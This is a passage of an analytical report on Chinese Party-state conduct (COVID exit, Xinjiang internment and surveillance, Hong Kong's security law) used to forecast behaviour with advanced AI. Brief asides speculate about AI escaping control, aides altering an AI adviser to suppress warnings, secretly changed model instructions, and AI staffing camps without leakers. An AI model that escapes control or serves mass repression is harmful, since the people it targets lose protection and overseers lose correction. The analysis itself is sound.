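The death toll is highly uncertain. The margin of error in Xiao and colleagues' estimate runs from 0.71 to 4.43 million deaths, and Fung and colleagues rate all four national studies they reviewed at high risk of bias. The best check comes from official death records in one district of Shanghai, where deaths were 174 percent above normal between early December and late February. Xiao and colleagues had estimated 176 percent for all of Shanghai in December and January. One district can't establish the national figure, but the match makes a toll above one million more likely than a lower one.

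### Comparing the toll with the American one

Adding the 17,900 excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 to the lowest and highest estimates for the exit gives a range for China's pandemic death toll up to early 2023. American authorities had recorded about 1.1 million deaths by then.

| | Deaths | Population | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, recorded | 1.1 million | 333 million | 3,300 |
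| China, lowest estimate | 0.73 million | 1,412 million | 520 |
| China, highest estimate | 2.58 million | 1,412 million | 1,830 |

The American death rate was therefore between about two and six times the Chinese one. The true gap is probably wider, because excess deaths in the United States exceeded recorded deaths. At the American rate, China would have lost about 4.7 million people. China's lower death rate is the strongest argument for the Party's handling of the pandemic, even if the highest estimate of deaths during the exit from zero-COVID is correct. Because the state had held the virus back for so long, most of China's infections came after vaccines existed and the virus had become less lethal.

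The United States is an easy standard to beat, however. Australia and New Zealand also kept the virus out at first, then stopped trying in the second half of 2021, after vaccinating most adults. New Zealand's total deaths over the pandemic were close to the normal level. Both countries had the advantage of being islands, but their example shows that a government could save lives early on without being unprepared when it lifted its controls.

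Defenders can also point out that within about ten days of the protests, Xi gave up a policy he had personally championed, whereas Mao responded to criticism at Lushan by pressing on with the Leap. Pei sees Xi's reversal as evidence of a pragmatic side to the regime. The Party has been less willing to learn from the episode in public. In February 2023 the Standing Committee called the exit a miracle in human history, which makes it risky for any official to study what went wrong.

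### Correcting a mistake made with AI

The early cover-up is weak evidence about personalized rule in particular, because officials also hid SARS in 2003 under a more collective leadership, and in Dali Yang's view Beijing became open about the outbreak sooner in 2020. The events of 2022 are more revealing, because Beijing had a detailed plan for ending zero-COVID nearly nine months before it acted, and the main obstacle was that nobody could safely press Xi to use it. Elected governments also made serious mistakes in the pandemic, but their critics could attack them openly from the start.

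As with the famine, better information would have solved only part of the problem. An AI system that read hospital records directly could have spotted the Wuhan cluster in December 2019, and local officials would have found it harder to bypass than a reporting network that relied on them to enter cases. But if an AI adviser had kept warning Xi in the spring of 2022 that zero-COVID would fail, his aides would have had good reason to alter the AI so that the warnings stopped.

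Victor Shih told Patel that Ding Xuexiang's call for brakes on AI reflects a fear that somebody, even inside the Party, could use the technology to take the Party's power. Such brakes might stop a rebellious official or a system that had escaped control. They would not stop a mistaken project that Xi himself supported, such as zero-COVID, which he could have ended at any time in 2022.

The lockdowns were easy to reverse once Xi Jinping decided to end them. If the leadership gave AI control of weapons or let it redesign its own successors, a nine-month delay in changing course could be far too long, and the decision might be irreversible. In 2022 the pressure to change came from a virus, a weak economy and crowds that the police had failed to prevent. With better surveillance, the police could have found the organisers beforehand, and lockdowns would have done much less damage to an economy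 run by machines.

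## Detention and surveillance in Xinjiang

The Party built a system in Xinjiang for finding people who might cause trouble later. Xinjiang is a region in China's far northwest with about 25 million people. More than half belong to mostly Muslim minorities, of which the Uyghurs are the largest. From 2017 the authorities detained roughly a million or more people from these minorities, usually without trial. Because the campaign met little resistance, it is one of the closest precedents for how the Party might act with far greater power.

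### From riots to mass internment

In July 2009 nearly 200 people died in ethnic riots in Urumqi, the regional capital. By the official count, most of the dead were Han Chinese, the country's ethnic majority. Attacks by Uyghur militants then grew deadlier. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in southwest China. Xi visited Xinjiang the next month, and on his last day there two militants blew themselves up outside a station in Urumqi. In May, attackers with explosives killed at least 39 people at a market in the city.

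Xi gave several private speeches during those weeks, four of which later leaked. As Ramzy and Buckley (2019) report in *‘Absolutely No Mercy’*, he called for a struggle against terrorism and separatism using the "organs of dictatorship". He did not order mass detention. He told officials not to discriminate against Uyghurs, and called proposals to restrict or eradicate Islam "biased, even wrong". But he did not share Hu Jintao's belief that economic growth would calm the region. He said the Baltic republics had been among the most developed parts of the Soviet Union and were the first to leave it. Xi wanted to change what people believed, and to use informants and new technology to root out resistance.

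Small indoctrination centres had already opened when Chen Quanguo arrived from Tibet in August 2016 to run Xinjiang. He filled its towns with street-corner police stations, and in 2017 he told officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up", a phrase the Party had earlier used about collecting taxes and measuring harvests. Officials received lists of suspicious behaviour, including growing a long beard, giving up alcohol and studying Arabic. The indoctrination centres grew into a network of large camps, where people spent months or years learning Chinese, praising the Party and renouncing their religious habits.

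### Leaked files, satellites and survivors

Few outsiders can investigate freely in Xinjiang, so much of the evidence comes from files that insiders leaked or a hacker took. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, has analysed most of them. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) describes each set and how it became public.

| Files | Published | Contents | Main finding |
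|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang Papers | 2019 and 2021 | Speeches by Xi and Chen, directives, an official's confession | Xi set the direction, and officials knew that many detainees had committed no crime |
| China Cables | 2019 | A telegram on running the camps, with four shorter bulletins | Guards had orders to run the camps like prisons |
| Karakax List | 2020 | A spreadsheet on 311 detainees in one county | Having too many children was the main reason for detention |
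| Xinjiang Police Files | 2022 | Tens of thousands of files from the police of two counties | More than 12 percent of one county's minority adults were in custody |

The Xinjiang Papers include a script for officials meeting university students who came home to find their parents gone. If a student asked whether a detained relative had committed a crime, officials were to admit that the relative had not, but say that "unhealthy thoughts" had infected his thinking. They were also to warn students that their own behaviour could lengthen the relative's detention. The telegram in the China Cables required double-locked doors and precautions against escape during lessons, meals and toilet breaks. In a speech in the Police Files, Chen told police to shoot dead anyone who tried to run away.

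Zenz accepts that someone could forge such material to discredit researchers. He checked the Police Files against official reports, identity numbers, camera data and satellite images, and concluded that only the Chinese government could have produced so much consistent material. VOA reports that Xinjiang officials have threatened to sue him for "blatant lies", and that some foreign critics say the media rely on him too heavily. This criticism is reasonable, since much of what the public knows comes through one researcher whose employer campaigns against communism. But two other academics reviewed the Xinjiang Papers. OHCHR (2022), an assessment by the United Nations human rights office, judged a number of the leaked documents highly likely to be authentic, and did not base any finding on them alone.

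Public tenders and satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on leaks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Evidence for China’s Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang*, also by Zenz, used 73 public tenders for building and equipping the camps. Some tenders specified watchtowers, fences and surveillance systems. In 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, used satellite images to identify more than 380 suspected detention sites. Such images can show walls and guard towers, but not how many people are inside or why.

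Survivors have described what happened inside, and some details of their accounts match police orders that leaked later. Omir Bekali testified in 2021 that officers had handcuffed him, put a black hood over his head and held him in shackles in a cell with 13 young Uyghur men. A 2017 police plan in the Police Files required officers to hood and shackle detainees when moving them, and warned against hoods that did not cover the whole face.

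### How many people were detained

The government has never published the total number of people detained. The first estimates were weak. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, for example, extrapolated its figure of about a million from interviews with people from eight villages. Later estimates use better evidence. Zenz reviews several in a 2022 article for ChinaFile, and the Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) adds one for formal prison sentences.

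| Evidence | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked spreadsheets from several townships | 0.9–1.8 million people interned at some point | The townships may not be typical |
| Police records for Konasheher county, 2018 | 12.3–12.7 percent of minority adults in custody | One county, in the heavily Uyghur south |
| Floor space built since 2016 | Room for at least a million more detainees | Capacity is not the same as occupancy |
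| Court statistics, prison sizes and local rates | About half a million prison terms since 2017 | Official court data have gaps |

Applying Konasheher's rate to the region's roughly 12 million minority adults would give about 1.5 million people in custody at once. That is probably too high, because the campaign was harshest in the south, where Konasheher is. The rows can't be added together, because many people went from a camp to a prison. Most of the evidence fits a peak of about a million people in camps and prisons, but the true figure could be several hundred thousand higher or lower.

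A secret speech that Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, gave in June 2018 supports the larger figures. He complained four times that Xinjiang held more detainees than it had room for. He also said that extremist religious thought had severely influenced more than two million people in southern Xinjiang, but he didn't say how many of them the police had detained or intended to detain.

### How the policing platform chose people

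The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system that combines data about everyone in Xinjiang and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch, an American campaign group, obtained a copy of the app that connects officers to the system and hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer it. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes the findings.

The platform first gathers data. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones record where people go. Drivers have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, and the platform receives records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials collect the rest by hand, often during home visits. They enter each person's height, blood type, car, bank account, religious practice and relatives abroad under the person's identity number.

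The platform then checks for anything it classifies as abnormal. Most of the app's rules are simple conditions of the form "if this, then investigate".

| What the platform notices | What the officer has to find out |
|---|---|
| Unusually high electricity use | Whether the person bought appliances, is renovating or has no explanation |
| Someone buying petrol for a car registered to another person | Why the names don't match |
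| A phone that has gone "off-grid" | Why it disappeared |
| A person who has stayed abroad "too long" | Where he went, why, and whom he knows there |
| A relative with a new phone number | Why the relative got it |

When a rule applies to someone, the platform sends a "mission" to a local officer's phone. The officer questions the person or their family, and may search the person's phone for any of 51 suspicious tools, including WhatsApp. The officer then fills in a form and decides whether the police should investigate further. Checkpoints use the same system. When a listed person passes through one, officers receive an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them at once.

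Human Rights Watch reports that officials found WhatsApp on the phone of a man who lived abroad and often travelled back to Xinjiang. He said that the app had come with the phone, and his wife, whom the organization calls Inzhu, sent a receipt to prove it, but the authorities soon took him to a camp. A man called Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after the police had released him as innocent. Officers told him that the list changed every day and advised him to stay at home.

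According to a bulletin in the China Cables, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to the camps and arrested another 706.

In principle, an officer could have cleared most of these people, but he had orders to round up everyone who should be rounded up, and a careless release could make him a suspect himself. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. These pressures gave officers strong reasons not to dismiss the results they checked, so a crude rule that flagged thousands of harmless people did more damage than it would have if officers had been free to dismiss them.

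Human Rights Watch examined only the app, in a version from November 2017, and describes the central system as largely a "black box". The app's simple rules suggest that the platform was less advanced than officials claimed. It also relied on an enormous amount of work by officials, whom transformative AI would not need. The region had sent 200,000 of them to visit and watch families, and one complained that colleagues' eyes were red from entering data.

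### Prison, labour and assimilation after the camps

The camps had largely emptied by late 2019, when the government announced that all "trainees" had graduated. Many detainees went home, but others received prison sentences, as did large numbers of people who had never been in a camp. According to the Xinjiang Victims Database, which collects individual cases, the average term is close to ten years, and courts often relied on copied evidence or punished people for things they had done long before. Helchem Pazil, now 79, received 17 years in 2019 for religious gatherings with friends and family six years earlier. ChinaFile's *Xinjiang Authorities Are Retroactively Applying Laws to Prosecute Religious Leaders as Criminals* (2024) describes guards carrying a Kazakh religious leader into court because 14 months of detention had left him barely able to sit up.

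Five-year sentences began to expire in large numbers only in 2022, and longer ones will continue into the 2030s. The database has documented 177 deaths in prison since 2017, and that count is surely incomplete. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Reported Death of Uyghur Woman Detained Since Age 14* relayed a news report that Rahile Omer had died at 23 while serving a 12-year sentence. Courts are still handing down sentences. In December 2026, Human Rights Watch reported that Zhengis Reskhan, a prominent Kazakh writer, had been sentenced to seven and a half years in prison.

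Officials have also moved many rural Uyghurs into factory and farm jobs, some in other provinces. The government presents these labour transfers as poverty reduction, and they provide wages. But a villager who refuses a job may look like an extremist, so it is hard to tell who has really consented. Boarding schools teach Uyghur children in Chinese, away from their parents. The state also planned to settle 300,000 Han Chinese in Uyghur areas.

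The most detailed recent testimony comes from Zhang Yabo, a police officer in Xinjiang from 2014 to 2023, who fled to Germany in August 2025 (Giesen, Obermaier and colleagues, *Escaped Policeman from China Provides an Inside Look at the Police State*, 2026). He described orders in early 2023 to meet quotas for short-term detention (Zenz, 2026). People could be locked up for missing a state ceremony or owning fitness equipment. Zhang also says that forced labour has spread and become harder to detect (Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China’s Police Apparatus*, 2026). He is one witness, and what he saw may not have happened everywhere, but his account suggests that officials kept using detention to frighten people well after the camps had closed.

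### The United Nations finding and the genocide dispute

The UN human rights office published its assessment on 31 August 2022, the last day of Michelle Bachelet's term as high commissioner. The office concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". Its staff had interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge. The South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says* reported that two thirds of the 26 former detainees among them described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment. China had urged the office not to publish the assessment. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the findings.

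Whether the campaign was also genocide depends mostly on intent. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Measures intended to prevent births within the group can qualify even without killing.

According to official statistics, Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half, from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. In 2018 doctors there performed 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. The government attributes the decline to later marriage, better education and equal enforcement of family planning laws, which had previously allowed minorities more children than the Han. Stricter enforcement probably explains much of the fall, but the Karakax List shows that officials interned some people for violating these laws.

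The Uyghur Tribunal's *Judgment* (2021) found that these measures amounted to genocide. The tribunal, an unofficial panel in London with no state backing, found no evidence of mass killing and based its verdict on the prevention of births alone. The United States government had already declared a genocide in January 2021. In August 2026, Human Rights Watch still called the repression crimes against humanity rather than genocide, a charge that does not require proof of an intent to destroy the group.

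The known documents support the narrower charge better. They show a plan to control Uyghurs, reduce their numbers relative to the Han and replace much of their culture with loyalty to the Party. It is less clear that they show an intent to destroy the Uyghurs physically, even in part. No international court is likely to settle the question, because China does not accept the World Court's jurisdiction over genocide and has not joined the International Criminal Court. The legal label matters less for forecasting the Party's behavior than the fact that officials used state power to decide how many children members of a minority should have.

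### Beijing's account

The Chinese government says that it faced terrorism and separatism, and that the camps were vocational centres where people who had committed minor offences learned Chinese, law and job skills. It also stresses that the attacks stopped and that tourists and investors returned. Defenders add that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with two long wars and indefinite detention at Guantánamo Bay, while China invaded no other country.

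The threat was real, and any government would have acted against it, but the response went far beyond the people involved in violence. By its own count, the government arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019. Even if all of them were guilty, a million detainees would outnumber them by almost 80 to one. The files are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the camps were vocational schools. The guards were armed and had orders to shoot, which a school wouldn't need, and one leaked list of detainees included a 77-year-old. Less sweeping police work might also have ended the attacks, which Ramzy and Buckley describe as small, scattered and unsophisticated, though nobody can test that now.

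### Orders from above and refusals below

Xi's 2014 speeches show that he wanted a harsh campaign, but not that he had planned the camps. In his speech, Zhao said that Xi, after hearing about overcrowding, had ordered Xinjiang to hire more staff, enlarge its detention facilities and spend more on them. Zhao had a strong incentive to credit Xi with the policy, but he was speaking in secret to the officials carrying it out, so he is unlikely to have invented the order. By 2018 at the latest, Xi knew about the mass detentions and supported them.

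It is less certain who designed the camps or decided how many people to detain. According to another ChinaFile article, the document that appears to have mandated the "training centers" came from Xinjiang's own justice department. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Innovating Repression* argues that pressure to round people up led local officials to detain far more than planned, and compares this with the excesses of zero-COVID. Xi would still be responsible, because he responded to the overcrowding by adding space. But this account suggests that repression can grow beyond what top leaders first intended in a system that punishes leniency much more than excess.

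Some officials refused to go along. Wang Yongzhi ran Yarkand, a county of about 900,000 people, nearly all of them Uyghur. At first he built two large detention facilities and put 20,000 people in them, but he later quietly released more than 7,000. According to a confession he may have signed under duress, he thought the detentions would deepen resentment, and he also feared that with so many workers detained he would miss his poverty targets and lose a promotion.

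The Party removed and prosecuted Wang, and had his confession read aloud to officials across Xinjiang. In 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into Party members there for failings in the "fight against separatism", over 20 times as many as the year before. Wang's refusal freed thousands of people, at least for a time, but did not stop the campaign. It is not known how many of them stayed free.

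Other people resisted by telling the outside world. A member of the Chinese political establishment leaked the Xinjiang Papers in the hope that Xi and other leaders would not escape blame. If aligned AI had run the camps and the police files, fewer people could have released detainees or copied documents. Wang also seems to have acted partly out of worry about a promotion, which an AI system would not have had.

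### A separatist threat or a general disposition

Several facts suggest that Xinjiang was a special case. The campaign followed years of deadly attacks in a border region with its own history of self-rule. Outside Xinjiang, the Party has put pressure on mosques but has not interned the Hui, a Chinese-speaking Muslim minority, on anything like the same scale. Most Han Chinese have never faced such treatment. James Leibold, a specialist on Chinese ethnic policy, argues in *The Spectre of Insecurity* that irrational fears of instability and of the country breaking up drove the internments. If he is right, a Party that felt safer might have been less cruel.

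The Party has also used similar methods where nobody wanted to secede. In 1999 it banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement with millions of mostly Han followers, after about 10,000 of them gathered peacefully outside the leadership's compound in Beijing. Police sent many followers to labour camps and to classes meant to make them renounce their beliefs. The movement had no territory and no record of terrorism, but like Islam in Xinjiang, it was a source of loyalty that the Party did not control.

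The Party therefore seems generally willing to use mass detention against groups whose loyalty it doubts, but only when it sees a serious threat. This would protect most people most of the time, since few belong to such a group. But the Party decides what counts as a threat, and a doctrine that favours prevention lets it treat a belief or a habit as one, as when officials in Xinjiang, who had started with a few hundred violent people, went on to investigate residents' electricity bills.

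Better AI could make this kind of repression narrower or broader. An accurate system might have picked out the few people planning attacks and left everyone else alone, which would have been cheaper and caused less resentment. Since 2019 the authorities have already replaced many checkpoints and visible police with less conspicuous surveillance. But inaccuracy was not the campaign's main problem. The script for students shows that officials knew they were detaining people who had committed no crime, and Chen doubted that even three or five years in a camp would change some of them. A system that could read people's beliefs more accurately would have identified more people for him to detain.

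## Hong Kong after the 2020 national security law

Unlike the people of Xinjiang, the people of Hong Kong had an outside guarantee of their rights. Britain governed the city, which has about 7.5 million people, until 1997, and China promised in a treaty with Britain to leave its freedoms and economic system alone for 50 years after that. In 2020, with 27 of those years left, China imposed a security law that ended organised opposition in the city.

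### What China promised

In the UK and Chinese governments' *Joint Declaration on the Question of Hong Kong* (1984), China said the city would have "a high degree of autonomy" in everything except foreign affairs and defence, and that its own courts would make final rulings. The declaration listed freedoms of speech, the press, assembly, association and strike. It also promised free movement of capital, a convertible currency and no taxation by Beijing. These policies were to "remain unchanged for 50 years".

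Britain and China registered the Sino-British Joint Declaration at the United Nations in 1985. The colonial government's *Implementation of the Sino-British Joint Declaration* (Hong Kong Year Book, 1995) called the treaty "the highest form of commitment between sovereign states". But it named no court or arbitrator to settle disputes, and the joint group that monitored it stopped work at the start of 2000.

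The National People's Congress wrote the promises into Chinese law in the *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (1990). Article 22 bars mainland departments from interfering in the city's own affairs. Article 23 requires Hong Kong to pass laws against treason, secession, sedition and subversion "on its own". The Congress's standing committee has the final power to interpret the Basic Law, so the government that made the promises also decides what they mean.

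Neither the Sino-British Joint Declaration nor the Basic Law set a date for full democracy. The Joint Declaration let Beijing appoint the city's chief executive after local "elections or consultations". The Basic Law made universal suffrage the "ultimate aim". Britain had not let residents choose their governor either, and it first allowed direct elections to the legislature in 1991.

### From retreat to imposition

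For years Beijing mostly kept its word, and at times it backed down. In 2003 the Hong Kong government tried to pass the security laws that Article 23 requires. About half a million people marched in protest, a pro-business party withdrew its support, and the government dropped the bill.

In 2014 Beijing offered a popular vote for chief executive, but only among two or three candidates approved by a committee of 1,200 people, most of them friendly to Beijing. Protesters blocked main roads for 79 days. The legislature rejected the plan in 2015, so the old system stayed.

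The largest protests began in June 2019, over a bill that would have let Hong Kong send criminal suspects to mainland courts. The government withdrew the bill, but by then protesters also wanted an inquiry into police conduct and universal suffrage. Some protesters threw petrol bombs, wrecked railway stations and attacked opponents. In November, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils on a turnout of 71 percent, which suggests that the movement had kept its public support despite the violence.

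Beijing then bypassed the city's legislature. On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed a security law for Hong Kong, and the public first saw the text when it took effect that night. *The Law of the People's Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), the Hong Kong government's official translation, sets out four groups of offences: secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign or external forces. The maximum penalty is life in prison. The chief executive chooses which judges may hear these cases, the justice secretary can order a trial without a jury, and courts rarely grant bail. Local courts have no jurisdiction over Beijing's new security office in the city.

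Beijing argues that national security was never part of Hong Kong's autonomy, and that the city had failed for 23 years to pass the laws that Article 23 required. The city did fail to pass them, but Article 23 gave that task to Hong Kong and did not say what would happen if it failed. Article 18 lets Beijing apply national laws on matters outside the city's autonomy, but it is hard to argue that subversion and sedition fall outside it, since Article 23 expressly assigns legislation against them to the city.

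In March 2021 Beijing rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. The public used to elect 35 of 70 legislators directly by district, and now elects 20 of 90. A committee vets every candidate after a check by the national security police, and nobody can challenge its decisions in court. The new legislature passed the Article 23 security law in March 2024, unanimously and within two weeks, 21 years after the first attempt failed.

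### The trial of the 47

In July 2020 the democrats held an unofficial primary to choose candidates for the legislature, and about 600,000 people voted. The organisers hoped to win a majority and then veto the budget until the chief executive gave in to their demands or resigned. Under the Basic Law, legislators can reject a budget, and the chief executive must resign if a newly elected legislature rejects it again.

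Prosecutors charged 47 of the organisers and candidates with conspiracy to commit subversion. The court held that using the veto to paralyse the government was an unlawful means of undermining state power, even without force. It convicted 45 of them, 31 after guilty pleas, and in November 2024 sentenced them to between four and ten years in prison. *In the courts* (biglychee, 2026) reports that eleven won permission in August 2026 to take their cases to the city's highest court, but adds that Beijing could override a ruling in their favour by issuing its own interpretation of the security law.

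One of the 45, the activist Joshua Wong, was due to leave prison in January 2027. While he was in prison, prosecutors charged him in a second case with conspiring to collude with foreign forces. He pleaded guilty, was sentenced to ten years in November 2026 and appealed on 3 December, as ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term* (2026) reports.

### Jimmy Lai and Apple Daily

Jimmy Lai founded Apple Daily, the city's most popular pro-democracy newspaper. Before the security law he openly asked the United States to impose sanctions on China and Hong Kong. Police raided the paper in 2020 and 2021, arrested its editors and froze its accounts, and it closed in June 2021. Lai has been in custody since 31 December 2020, mostly in solitary confinement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of deepening erosion of rights in Hong Kong* (2026).

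In December 2025 three judges convicted Jimmy Lai of two counts of conspiracy to collude with foreign forces and one of conspiracy to publish seditious material. The UK government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026) summarises their 855-page judgment. The judges said Lai "was not on trial for his political views" and treated what he did before the national security law took effect only as background. But they found that he had kept seeking sanctions afterwards, in language that was "indirect, implicit and subtle", and that an implied request is enough for collusion, whether or not any government acts on it. They also found 17 of 161 articles seditious because they were meant to stir up hatred of the authorities.

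Jimmy Lai received 20 years in prison in February 2026, the longest sentence so far under the security law, and former colleagues received six to ten years, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Jimmy Lai sentenced to 20 years in prison* (2026). He is 79 and has decided not to appeal. The Straits Times' *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets* (2026) reports that the government now wants to confiscate more than HK$120 million (about US$15 million) in bank deposits and company shares. His lawyer argued that this would punish him a second time. The judges promised a ruling "within six months, if not earlier", according to The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026).

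### Arrests and closures

The number of arrests is small for a city of this size. By June 2026 police had arrested 401 people for endangering national security and courts had convicted 182, according to government figures in Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026). Chief Executive John Lee said in 2025 that the law had led to about 66 arrests a year, out of roughly 30,000 for all offences, The Standard reported. That is about one arrest in 450. *Awaiting Justice*, a Reuters count of 238 cases by Arranz, Bankova and colleagues, found that the 127 people sentenced had received an average of more than three and a half years.

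The pace of arrests has not slowed, however. Police had made 332 arrests by June 2025 and made another 69 in the following year, although the protests had ended long before and the best-known activists were already in prison or abroad. Many recent targets are little known. The British report describes an 18-year-old charged with sedition over slogans on a toilet wall.

Police also arrested at least 10,279 people over the 2019 protests, mostly under ordinary criminal law. By April 2025, about 3,000 had faced court proceedings and about 7,000 were still under investigation.

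Arrest counts understate the law's effect because most of the organisations that closed did so without a trial. Two news sites shut down within days of each other around the end of 2021, Stand News after a police raid and Citizen News out of concern for its staff. The largest teachers' union, the main independent trade union federation and the group that had organised the biggest marches also dissolved in 2021. The Democratic Party, which had worked within the political system since 1994, voted to disband in December 2025, with no member voting against.

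### Beijing's case and the replies to it

The Party's defenders point to 2019, when parts of the city were unsafe for months and the local government could not restore order. They argue that any state would have responded, and that Beijing, unlike in 1989, did not send in the army. Lai and others did lobby a foreign power to punish their own government. The Standard's *Hong Kong marks six years of National Security Law with 394 arrests* reports that China's security ministry credits the law with making Hong Kong one of the world's safest cities again.

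Official crime figures are weak evidence for or against that claim. Recorded crime fell by 5.9 percent in 2025 and violent crime by 15.9 percent, according to the Hong Kong Police Force's *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2025* (2026). But the 89,137 crimes recorded that year were far above the roughly 54,000 in 2018, before the protests, mainly because online fraud has grown. The end of large protests and street fighting is better evidence that order was restored. Both had already faded when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, though they might well have returned without the law.

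Officials also accuse Britain of double standards. The Hong Kong government's *HKSAR Government strongly condemns and firmly rejects the UK six-monthly report* (2026) counts nearly 4,000 recent British arrests under security and counter-terrorism laws, mostly of demonstrators supporting a banned group. Per capita, that is about as many as Hong Kong has made in six years. This is a fair criticism, but British opposition parties and newspapers can attack the ban, and voters can remove the government that imposed it. In Hong Kong, the law's main effect was to remove the people who could have campaigned for its repeal.

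Violence can't explain the choice of targets either. The 47 had organised a vote, and Lai had published a newspaper. Criminal law already covered riot, arson and bomb-making, and courts had been using it. In September 2025 a jury acquitted seven people of conspiring to plant bombs, a charge brought under an anti-terrorism law that keeps jury trials, but convicted three of them of a lesser bombing offence. A senior national security officer then said that police would use the security laws in similar cases.

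In November 2025, a fire killed at least 168 people in apartment blocks in Tai Po district. Police arrested a student on suspicion of sedition after the student handed out flyers asking for an independent inquiry. Three days later, John Lee announced a review led by a judge. The government accepted part of the student's demand but would not let residents organise to press for it.

### What Beijing kept

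| Promise | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Free movement of capital, convertible currency | Kept, with the Hong Kong dollar still tied to the US dollar |
| Separate budget and no taxes for Beijing | Kept |
| Independent courts | Largely kept in commercial and ordinary criminal cases, but not in security cases |
| Free press | Most large critical outlets closed; some small ones survive |
| Freedom of association and assembly | Main opposition parties gone, no large protests |
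| Universal suffrage as the "ultimate aim" | Further away than in 2019 |

Even the British government, which says China has been in "ongoing non-compliance" with the Sino-British Joint Declaration since 2021, finds no evidence of official interference in ordinary court cases. Hong Kong raised more money from new share listings in 2025 than any other financial centre. Its legislators can still defeat the government on some subjects. In September 2025 they voted 71 to 14 against a government bill to recognise same-sex partnerships, although the highest court had ordered the government to create some form of recognition.

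The Party's choices closely match its doctrine of political security. It removed the institutions that could challenge its rule and kept those that made money without threatening it. It also used less force than in Xinjiang. There were no mass camps, and people could leave. Britain alone had granted more than 230,000 visas under a special scheme by September 2025. The Party had nearly complete control of the city but did not use its harshest methods, perhaps because they would have scared investors away from the financial centre.

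Beijing also limits commercial freedom when it sees a political interest. In 2025 the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison agreed to sell its ports outside China to a group led by an American investor. Mainland regulators delayed the sale, and Bloomberg reported that a Chinese state shipping company was seeking veto rights in the deal.

### Promises that nobody could enforce

Beijing does not accept that it broke its promises. In *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK’s Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026), the Chinese Embassy in the UK says the treaty is "essentially about China's resumption of the exercise of sovereignty" and gives Britain no right to interfere. This reading leaves little purpose for the treaty's provisions on freedoms and its 50-year term. Britain can do little about it. A minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Joshua Wong* (2026) describes British policy as calling for the law's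 repeal and raising concerns "at every opportunity". The United States went further in 2020 by sanctioning officials and ending Hong Kong's special trade treatment, but Beijing kept the law.

China's growing strength partly explains why the Party broke its promise to Hong Kong. The city's economy was about 18 percent of the size of the mainland's in 1997 and little more than 2 percent in 2020, so Beijing had less to lose. But the share had already fallen below 4 percent by 2010, and the city's main freedoms lasted another decade. The protests of 2019 and the democrats' election victory gave the Party a reason to act. It seems to have kept the promise while doing so was useful or required little sacrifice, and to have broken it when it felt threatened and expected no serious consequences.

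That pattern suggests the Party would probably keep its commitment to human control of AI, because a system that escaped control would endanger the Party too. Any promise to limit how it used AI against its own citizens, or to let independent bodies inspect or overrule it, would be much less reliable. Hong Kong's guarantees were unusually specific, with a list of freedoms and a fixed term. Xi's offers in Shanghai to share AI's benefits are much vaguer, so he could abandon them without clearly breaking his word.

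Hong Kong is weaker evidence about whether the Party would keep promises to foreign countries. Other countries accept that the city is Chinese territory, and China has generally respected its border treaties. The Party also acted under pressure from a crisis, which a government with a decisive advantage might never face. But it accepted a setback abroad, because the crackdown discredited its offer of the same "one country, two systems" formula in Taiwan.

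An agreement on AI would also be harder to police. The 2020 law was public on the night it took effect, but a government could secretly train a forbidden model or change a model's instructions. By the time other countries found out, they might have no way to respond.

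## Experiments and surveys on public opinion and government response

In Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the Party acted against people it saw as a threat. Most Chinese people deal with it over ordinary matters, such as getting a welfare payment or stopping a factory from polluting. They can't vote out the officials who handle these requests, yet many of those officials help. Political scientists use the term "responsiveness" for the degree to which officials act on citizens' requests and complaints. They have measured it by sending officials thousands of requests, changing one detail at random and comparing the results.

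### Letters to local governments

Most Chinese counties run a website where residents can put questions to officials. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, used these sites to send a letter to 2,103 counties, nearly three quarters of the total. The writer, a man with a common name, said he and his wife had lost their jobs and had to support his sick mother and a son at school. His neighbourhood committee had told him he did not qualify for *dibao*, China's minimum income payment. He asked the county to help him get it.

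About a quarter of the counties received only this letter. For the rest, the researchers added a sentence or two before the final request.

| What the letter added | Counties that replied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Other people had the same problem, and they might see what they could do together | 42% |
| The writer would have to report the matter to higher officials | 40% |
| The writer was a loyal Party member of long standing | 36% |

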